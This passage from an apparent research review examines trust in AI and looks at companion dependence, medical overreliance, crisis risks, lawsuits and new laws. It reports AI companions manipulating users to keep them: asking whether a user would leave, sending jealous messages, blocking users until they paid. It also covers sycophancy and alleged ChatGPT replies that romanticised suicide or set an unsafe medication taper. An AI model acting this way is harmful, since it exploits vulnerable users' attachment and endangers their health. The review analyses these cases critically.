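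Fike and colleagues also cite work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw on repairing trust, which suggests that apologies, explanations or greater transparency may be needed after a failure. Repairing trust brings it closer to reliability only if the system has improved or people had become too suspicious of it. If a chatbot apologises for giving the wrong deadline but still doesn't look up the court's rules, the woman would be safer if the apology didn't restore her trust.

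### What each intervention changed

The table separates changes in the amount of trust or reliance from changes in how well people told good advice from bad.

| Intervention | Overall trust or reliance | Telling good advice from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Higher with high-confidence labels, lower with low ones | Better when the label fitted the advice; not compared with having no label |
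| Overstated or understated confidence | Higher when overstated, lower when understated | Worse results than with calibrated scores |
| Telling people that the scores are miscalibrated, with feedback | Trust fell | No better overall, since people also rejected more good advice |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Lower in one experiment, higher in another | No reliable improvement |
| Ranges and hedged wording | Ranges raised trust; hedging raised willingness to rely | Not measured |
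| Explanations | Can raise reliance on right and wrong answers alike | Likely to help if they make the answer easier to check |
| Admitting a weakness | No detectable change when people saw the same examples | No clear improvement, and only in ratings |
| Fixed disclaimer | Lower on the jars | Better on logic questions, no better on the jars |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Less overreliance | Can improve the combined result |
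| Leaving out the final answer | Lower | No reliable improvement |
| AI that visibly corrects an expert | Lower for the expert after a mistake, unchanged for the AI | Not measured |

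## When does trust in a companion become harmful dependence?

Researchers can identify overreliance on an AI's advice by checking whether the user accepted a wrong answer. They have no equivalent test for comfort. If a chatbot tells a woman whose mother has died that it is sorry, and asks what her mother was like, there is no correct answer to compare its reply with.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes reliance on an AI as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. The paper looks at the form of reliance rather than its intensity, because a threshold based on intensity would mean deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. The woman's use would be compulsive if she kept opening the app after deciding to stop, exclusive if she no longer rang her sister, and autonomy-reducing if she let the chatbot decide whether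 her anger at her brother was justified. An hour's conversation every night could involve all of these or none, so counting hours isn't enough to identify overreliance.

These criteria still require judgement. A housebound man may talk only to a chatbot because he has nobody else, and the chatbot didn't cause his isolation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern overreliance involves assumptions about where people should find support. They also treat overreliance as separate from harm, so that researchers can check whether one leads to the other.

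### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

The strongest evidence on what makes people attached comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship by adjusting the inside of the language model, Llama 3.1 70B. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Using thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one formal, the researchers trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes friendly replies more likely when they add it at one layer and formal replies more likely when they subtract it:

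$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1 the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in its bond with the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, judging by how 100 models answered the same test prompts.

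The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, and 1,820 finished. They talked to their version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own lives or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the positive doses with the negative ones.

| Outcome | Difference due to relationship-seeking |
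|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
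| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Attachment peaked when the AI's relationship-seeking was set to about 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. Discussing their own lives raised people's reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the AI's relationship-seeking did. Memory had little effect.

The appeal of the warm chatbots faded, with their lead in engagement over the cold ones shrinking from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People in every group also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week, slightly faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they like less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that the warm chatbots produced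 one extra case for every 23 people who used them. Those figures imply rates of about 25% with the warm chatbots and 21% with the cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with either kind.

The measure of wanting is also weak because it rests on one question about sadness. The rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can be sad that something is ending without craving it, and this was also the end of a paid task. Pay can't explain the differences between doses, since everyone received it, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) might explain some of them. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used, so people may have become attached to the agreement as much as to the warmth.

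A month of warm conversations with an AI made people more attached but didn't measurably change their emotional health. The narrow range around zero rules out all but a small average effect. But the conversations were short and scheduled, so the trial can't show how long, unplanned conversations late at night affect people.

### What the chatbot caused and what heavy use predicted

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to nearly 28.

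The next table gives their regression coefficients. Negative numbers mean that people ended the trial less lonely or less dependent, allowing for their earlier scores.

| Factor | Did the researchers assign it? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
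| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| More trust in the chatbot | No | – | +0.13 |

Only the voices and topics can count as causes, and their effects were small. The estimates of these effects need careful interpretation because they hold daily time constant, although the voices changed it. People used text for 4.4 minutes a day and the engaging voice for 6.2. If extra time makes people more dependent, holding it constant hides part of the engaging voice's effect. The apparent advantages of voice also faded with heavier use, and at high use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people with text.

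Heavy users ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk to the AI, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked more because she was lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the trial would not account for this, because the breakup came later.

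The finding about trust is weaker still because Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so they can't show that people who trusted the chatbot early became dependent on it later. Dependence might have increased their trust, or both might have grown because they enjoyed the conversations. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, so the trial provides little evidence about people who already depend heavily on a chatbot.

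### Signs of overreliance in real chats

Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were purely role play. Coders checked each one for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm, meaning a bad outcome linked to the user's interaction with the AI. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%).

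The larger figure does not measure overreliance, because about 62% of the 1,711 coded instances were people sharing their private lives or treating the AI as a genuine companion, as when one user asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Neither behaviour is compulsive or exclusive, and neither reduces autonomy. Claims that the AI was uniquely important, remarks about not needing to talk to anyone else, and compulsive return together made up 22 instances, or about 1%. The coded behaviours were also concentrated in a few relationships, as five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of them.

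Donated chats could also miss the worst cases. Among the 63 people whose transcripts had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours. A history that short can't show someone returning night after night despite wanting to stop, and a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it.

Nguyen and colleagues found that overreliance behaviours and harm often occurred together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. A miserable relationship could lead someone both to confide in a chatbot and to feel sad. One woman wrote that she was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had no one else, which suggests that her isolation came before the reliance. The definitions also overlap, since "emotional dependence" is one of the behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms. That pair accounts for 11 of the 25 times that emotional dependence coincided with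 harm. Some harms had little to do with dependence. The study counted one man's distress as relational harm, but the cause was a bad reply from Replika, which asked for his name after he told it that his wife was cheating on him.

In this analysis, "parasocial trust" means treating an AI's personal advice or assessment as credible, which users did in 22 transcripts. The word "parasocial" usually describes a one-sided bond, such as a viewer's with a television presenter. One man kept asking a chatbot called Psychologist what to do about a girl he liked. Parasocial trust coincided with harm 21 times, and 11 of those harms were dependency. The coders did not record whether the advice was good, so the label covers well-placed trust as well as overtrust.

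Emotional deference is a separate label for when users let an AI decide questions about their own feelings or relationships, such as whether a reaction was justified. Someone can believe what a chatbot says about her marriage and still make up her own mind. Deference is closer to a loss of autonomy, as when she can't form a view until the chatbot has answered.

### How young adults describe it

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent, but only five of the 74 mentioned companionship. The group talked instead about using a chatbot constantly and in every setting, saving effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and feelings. One person felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision and, when very anxious,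 felt unable to feel better without talking to one.

People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. But on existing questionnaires about AI dependence, even the 74 who felt dependent mostly disagreed with the statements. Their median response to the statement that they couldn't bear to lose access was the strongest possible disagreement. Some may have called themselves dependent only because they used chatbots a lot. Alternatively, many of the questionnaires draw on addiction research, and could fail to detect dependence in someone who would not miss a chatbot emotionally but has stopped making decisions without it. Milton and colleagues favour the second explanation.

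Accounts of romantic companions sound more like compulsion. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report that seven of 16 young adults had broken up with a companion and five of the seven went back. One, who couldn't stay away for more than a few days, said, "It feels like taking drugs." Another's conversations grew from about two hours to the whole day. But heavy reliance can end by itself when the trouble behind it passes. One man found he no longer needed his companion once his exams were over, and a woman who had turned to hers after a breakup deleted the app about two months later.

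These appear to be the same 16 people whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, since their details match, so the two papers don't confirm each other. Together the papers show why a user's return to a companion isn't always a sign of compulsion. One man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it asked whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. Another companion sent a woman jealous notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend. A third blocked its user whenever they quarrelled, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

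Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Their evidence fits that view, but interviews and chat excerpts can't establish what a company intended. One companion that threatened suicide, for example, was playing a user-created character based on a mentally ill character in a book. The threat may have come from that role rather than from a plan to keep customers, though the company was still responsible for allowing it.

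### Does it relieve loneliness?

Most of the 16 young adults thought their relationships had done them good overall. They felt understood and more confident, and some said they had learned to communicate better or become clearer about how a partner should treat them. These accounts come from the same self-selected group as the accounts of dependence, and someone who feels better two months after a breakup might have recovered anyway.

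The trials offer only modest support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points out of 100 better with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to lasting wellbeing. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly, but everyone used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Chen and Hiniker cite work by De Freitas and colleagues that found AI companions reduce loneliness. The month-long trials don't contradict this finding, because they mainly compared one chatbot with another rather than with no chatbot.

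In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group with the longer break, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Broader wellbeing and mood did not change.

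Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the study is only indirect evidence about companions. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for it. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Those who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, so the result does not support the idea that more time per day makes people lonelier.

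A chatbot could relieve loneliness in the evening and still add to it over a year. During the longer break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. A habit of asking the chatbot could gradually remove these occasions for contact. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, similarly found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people. The survey was not an experiment, and most users did not respond the second time. The net effect probably also depends on who else is available, since someone like the housebound man has few conversations for a chatbot to displace.

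### Remedies that look at patterns over time

If harmful dependence shows up as compulsion, exclusivity and loss of autonomy, a safety check on each separate reply will miss it. Nguyen and colleagues propose interventions that start gently and fit the user's pattern of behavior. When a user keeps deferring to the AI, it could ask for her view before giving its own, or offer several possibilities instead of a verdict. When she begins to treat it as her only support, it could encourage her to think of other sources of support. They argue that more intrusive steps need stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

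They did not test these interventions, and detecting the patterns is hard. In a test where one message in five was a true example, language models recognised 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. The models missed every example of the other two, compulsive return and not needing to talk to others, though there were only six. True examples are much rarer in the full set of chats. There were 16 claims of exclusivity among 12,726 user messages, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 127 false alarms. Monitoring also requires a company to analyse its users' most intimate conversations, and the company could use the same signals to keep them talking.

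Even encouraging someone to seek help can hurt them. One woman in the donated chats became more distressed when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. A companion that suggests other support needs to ask what support the person can get.

Given the results from Zhao and colleagues, an occasional break is worth trying for people who mainly use AI for work, but the results may not apply to someone who relies on a companion for comfort. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who couldn't face stopping. A reminder to take a break after a long session may also miss the people Milton and colleagues describe, who open a chatbot many times a day. Tracking how often someone returns, and whether that is increasing, would be a better way to detect this pattern.

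Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as a person uses it more. Their results are a reason for caution, since heavy users of the neutral voice did worse than heavy users of text on some measures. Sudden coldness could also feel like rejection, which companies would avoid by making the chatbot less relationship-seeking from the start. Companies usually train models on people's preferences after short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually found the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A company that asked users again after a month might therefore choose a different design.

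Companies can make a companion easy to leave without having to detect harmful dependence. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, follow the user's level of intimacy without escalating it, and stop ending every reply with a question. A company could also let users pause without losing a streak or relationship level. If leaving were easy, continued use would be better evidence of what the user wanted.

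### When a companion changes or closes

Sometimes the company ends the relationship. Nguyen and colleagues cite Jaime Banks's research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, which users experienced as losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Smaller changes can hurt too. One of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* lost part of a conversation and could no longer open the chat. She wrote to the company and later learned that the conversation might never be restored. Another wondered after each update whether her companion was still himself or a different model with the same memories. Chen and Hiniker also describe a man who stopped confiding in his companion because it kept losing track of the conversation and he would have had to explain everything again.

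Distress at losing an AI companion to a product change shows emotional dependence, but not necessarily overreliance. People grieve for friends and pets without having relied on them compulsively or exclusively. The harm comes partly from the attachment and partly from how the company handles the change, and the company's handling is easier to fix.

Kirk and colleagues' trial took away a chatbot that people had talked to for a month, so the researchers planned for the ending. They explained the purpose of the research to everyone, provided information about relationships with AI, and gave participants the option to say goodbye, which 44% did. A farewell can backfire if the chatbot responds coldly. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

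A company closing a companion could do much the same by giving users several weeks' notice, an optional last conversation and a copy of their chats. Before a major update, it could let people try the new version while the old one still works. None of these studies tested such measures in a real closure. With notice, the woman who talks about her mother every night would at least have time to tell her sister that the conversations are about to stop.

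## How does excessive trust do harm in medicine, mental health crises and adolescence?

Trusting a chatbot too much does little harm if the user discovers its mistakes in time, but in some settings she probably won't. A mistake about her health can do serious harm, and she may not know enough to check the answer or may learn the truth too late. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that a painkiller is safe with her other medicine, she might feel well for weeks. If she then fell ill, she and her doctor might not connect the illness with the chatbot's advice. Pain or fear could also make her less critical of its answers, though this is hard to test because most such medical experiments assign invented symptoms to healthy people.

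*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) argues that people often lack the knowledge to verify health answers, so the key decision is whether to ask a chatbot a particular question at all. The woman could make that decision calmly and in advance, but only if she knew which questions chatbots handle badly.

### Lay people who follow wrong advice

A fluent explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study led by Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care doctors, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

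If those figures are percentage points, the explanations help lay people on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, since 13 × 0.62 is roughly 21 × 0.38. A good tool would easily exceed that accuracy. But the average counts all mistakes equally, and missing a melanoma is much worse than making an unnecessary appointment.

People are better at judging chatbot advice about familiar complaints. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave advice about chest pain, a rash, a headache, heartburn or a feverish child. On average, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate replies were accurate, and 23% said the same of the inaccurate ones. They did worst on a headache with disturbed vision, where 36% accepted the wrong advice. For one of the accurate replies about the child, 30% disagreed that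 it was accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate themselves, without a clinician, and participants only reported what they would do.

There is some evidence that people act on such advice. In a survey of 2,460 adults, *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* found that 285 (11.6%) had put off or cancelled health care because of advice from an AI. Only 1,525 had used AI for health advice, so the rate among users was about 19%. The survey can't show how many of them needed the care, and someone who stayed home with a cold may have made the right choice. About a third of the respondents were students and 29% worked in technology, so they were not typical patients.

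Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a lawsuit alleging a much worse outcome. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is true, she had no safe way to find out that the schedule was wrong.

### Correct suggestions that get lost

People can also do badly with a chatbot that can answer correctly. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would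 normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full case description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

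The first drop happened partly because people left out information the chatbot needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

The second drop, from about 69% to under 34.5%, happened after the chatbot had given a correct suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

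This study mainly shows failed communication. Participants would have scored about twice as well if they had copied down everything the chatbot suggested, so excessive trust can't explain why they did poorly at naming relevant conditions. Some may have distrusted the correct suggestion, and others may have missed it among the wrong ones. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

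The models were less reliable at recommending what to do. On their own, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while participants who used them chose correctly in under 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Trusting the models more would have helped participants a little here, but the models were still wrong nearly half the time. They were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each participant saw only one reply, so neither could notice the contradiction.

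The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable. A model that asks better questions could prevent much of the first loss. It might also prevent the second, depending on how it presents the answer, which tests of medical knowledge don't measure. Simulated patients don't predict this well either. Language models playing the participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores in each situation were unrelated to those of real people.

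### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Medical training protects against some of these errors. In Xu's study, doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. But doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion.

Other trials found doctors more vulnerable to AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared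 with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Part of that gap may have arisen because correct recommendations improved the other doctors' scores on the same cases. The trial shows that doctors do worse with faulty advice than with sound advice, but because no group worked without AI, it doesn't show that they would have done better alone.

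A study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how an AI system's good record can make experts less careful. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
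|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. As in the trial with GPT-4o, the gap is between accuracy with wrong suggestions and accuracy with correct ones, and it would probably be smaller if measured against radiologists working unaided. The suggestions came from a simulated AI with a high error rate.

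An AI can influence doctors and nurses even when they don't trust it much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most doctors gave those patients more doses. The doctors' general attitude to AI and their view of the system's reliability made no detectable difference. A hospital that used a questionnaire to find overtrusting staff could therefore miss many of those who follow bad advice. Results vary between specialties, though. The pilot study cites work by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied on AI very little, but more when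 it was right.

Warning doctors about the particular case may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors who saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors inserted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Deliberately inserted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Models that share training data could also make the same natural mistake, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation.

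### Doctors who ignore good advice

Trusting AI too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much if the AI is better than the doctor. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another study they cite, language models improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally, and the models alone again did better than the doctors using them.

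*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine more than their usual resources did. Bean and colleagues cite it as evidence that such models don't improve doctors' reasoning. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the result may mean that doctors resist ChatGPT's reasoning even when it is correct. The doctors could also have asked poor questions or left out important details, as lay people did, in which case more trust would not have helped.

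Harm from undertrust is harder to see. If an AI would diagnose 90 patients in 100 correctly and a doctor 75, a doctor who always ignores the AI makes 15 more mistakes than one who always follows it. The misdiagnosed patients may never learn that the AI would have been right, whereas a patient who followed a chatbot's bad advice can often show the conversation to a lawyer. Lawsuits and news reports will therefore make overtrust look more common, relative to undertrust, than it is.

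### How a chatbot can keep someone from help

In a mental health crisis, a chatbot can do harm without getting any facts wrong. It is available at night, when friends are asleep and clinics are closed. If talking to it brings some relief, the person has less reason to call anyone else, even though they are still in danger.

Excessive trust can do more harm when a chatbot tends to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who is suicidal may believe that her family would be better off without her. Her sister would probably argue, but the chatbot might accept the belief and sympathise with her. If it has already helped her with her medicine, an appeal and months of grief, she may give its reply more weight and feel that it knows her better than a stranger on a crisis line, to whom she would have to explain everything from the beginning.

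This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots did not change average emotional health, but serious harm to a few people in crisis might not show up in an average.

Availability can also be a chatbot's main benefit. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), an essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, cites health service data showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. The essay reports that some research has found short-term reductions in anxiety, particularly among people without access to therapy, and that the UK Council for Psychotherapy wants governments to invest in public AI companions. But short-term relief from anxiety doesn't show that a chatbot can handle a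 crisis safely, so the two need separate tests.

A chatbot built for therapy could avoid some of the problems of a companion app. Its makers can count it as a success when a patient needs it less, and can arrange for a clinician to take over in an emergency. The Bennett School essay argues that the creators of any AI that offers therapy should meet the same licensing and oversight rules as human therapists. Those rules would be easiest to apply to products sold as therapy, but many people confide in general-purpose chatbots, which can act as therapists even when they aren't advertised that way.

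### What the court cases have established

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against a companion app. She sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. According to the newspaper Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. In January 2026 she settled with the company, its two founders and Google before trial, and ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The terms were not public. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it.

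The death and the settlement are established, but no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement doesn't show whether it did.

As of 1 December 2026, a judge in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for defective products. The families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a defect in its design.

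One of the suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. According to the suit, it later acted as a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. The suit alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. His father told Focal News, "We felt that our son is totally safe."

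If the account is accurate, the family came to trust ChatGPT through ordinary, harmless use, which gave them little evidence of how it would respond to a suicidal teenager. Their trust lacked functional specificity, meaning that it didn't distinguish between different uses of ChatGPT. The parents' trust mattered as well as the teenager's.

Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what would have happened without it. Because so many people use chatbots, some would confide in one before a suicide even if chatbots had no effect on the risk. How ChatGPT should have responded is also debatable. Ending the conversation could leave a suicidal person alone, so continuing it while urging them to contact someone nearby might be safer.

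On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that the company designed ChatGPT to build trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders.

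These suits focus on what the company told people about its product as well as on what the chatbot wrote. A company's false assurance of safety can lead parents who have never used the chatbot to trust it too much and stop checking. The states' and families' claims remain allegations.

### Do adolescents trust differently?

There is little direct evidence on adolescents, because most of the experiments recruited adults. Everyone in the trial by Bean and colleagues was over 18. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between age and trust, but their youngest group was 18 to 24. Jones and colleagues found that false arguments easily persuaded students, but those students were about 21 on average.

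The Bennett School essay quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. It also gives early results from a survey of 750 people in the UK, which don't separate teenagers from adults. Nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. Young people may need company more, since official figures cited in the essay show that chronic loneliness is nearly four times as common among people aged 16 to 29 as among those aged 70 and over.

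Adolescents' circumstances can justify protecting them even if they trust chatbots no more than adults do. A 14-year-old has less experience to check advice against. She may need a parent to arrange a doctor's appointment, and she may be hiding the problem from her parents. A chatbot then becomes the easiest place to take it, especially if she already uses one for homework. Companion apps can add pressure through features such as the streaks and relationship levels that Common Sense Media's testers found in Grok when they used teenagers' accounts.

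### What the new laws require

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have suicide prevention protocols, tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and give minors regular reminders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have restricted minors' access to companions. He argued that keeping young people away from AI would not prepare them for a future in which it is everywhere.

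California went further within a year. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The laws signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, these include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations. Companies must offer several ways to verify age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

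The Bennett School essay finds gaps in the rules outside the United States. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some companion content, but the essay argues that it neglects designs that make users believe a chatbot cares about them. The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition based on biometric data, but not systems that infer feelings from conversation.

### Does it help to say "this is an AI"?

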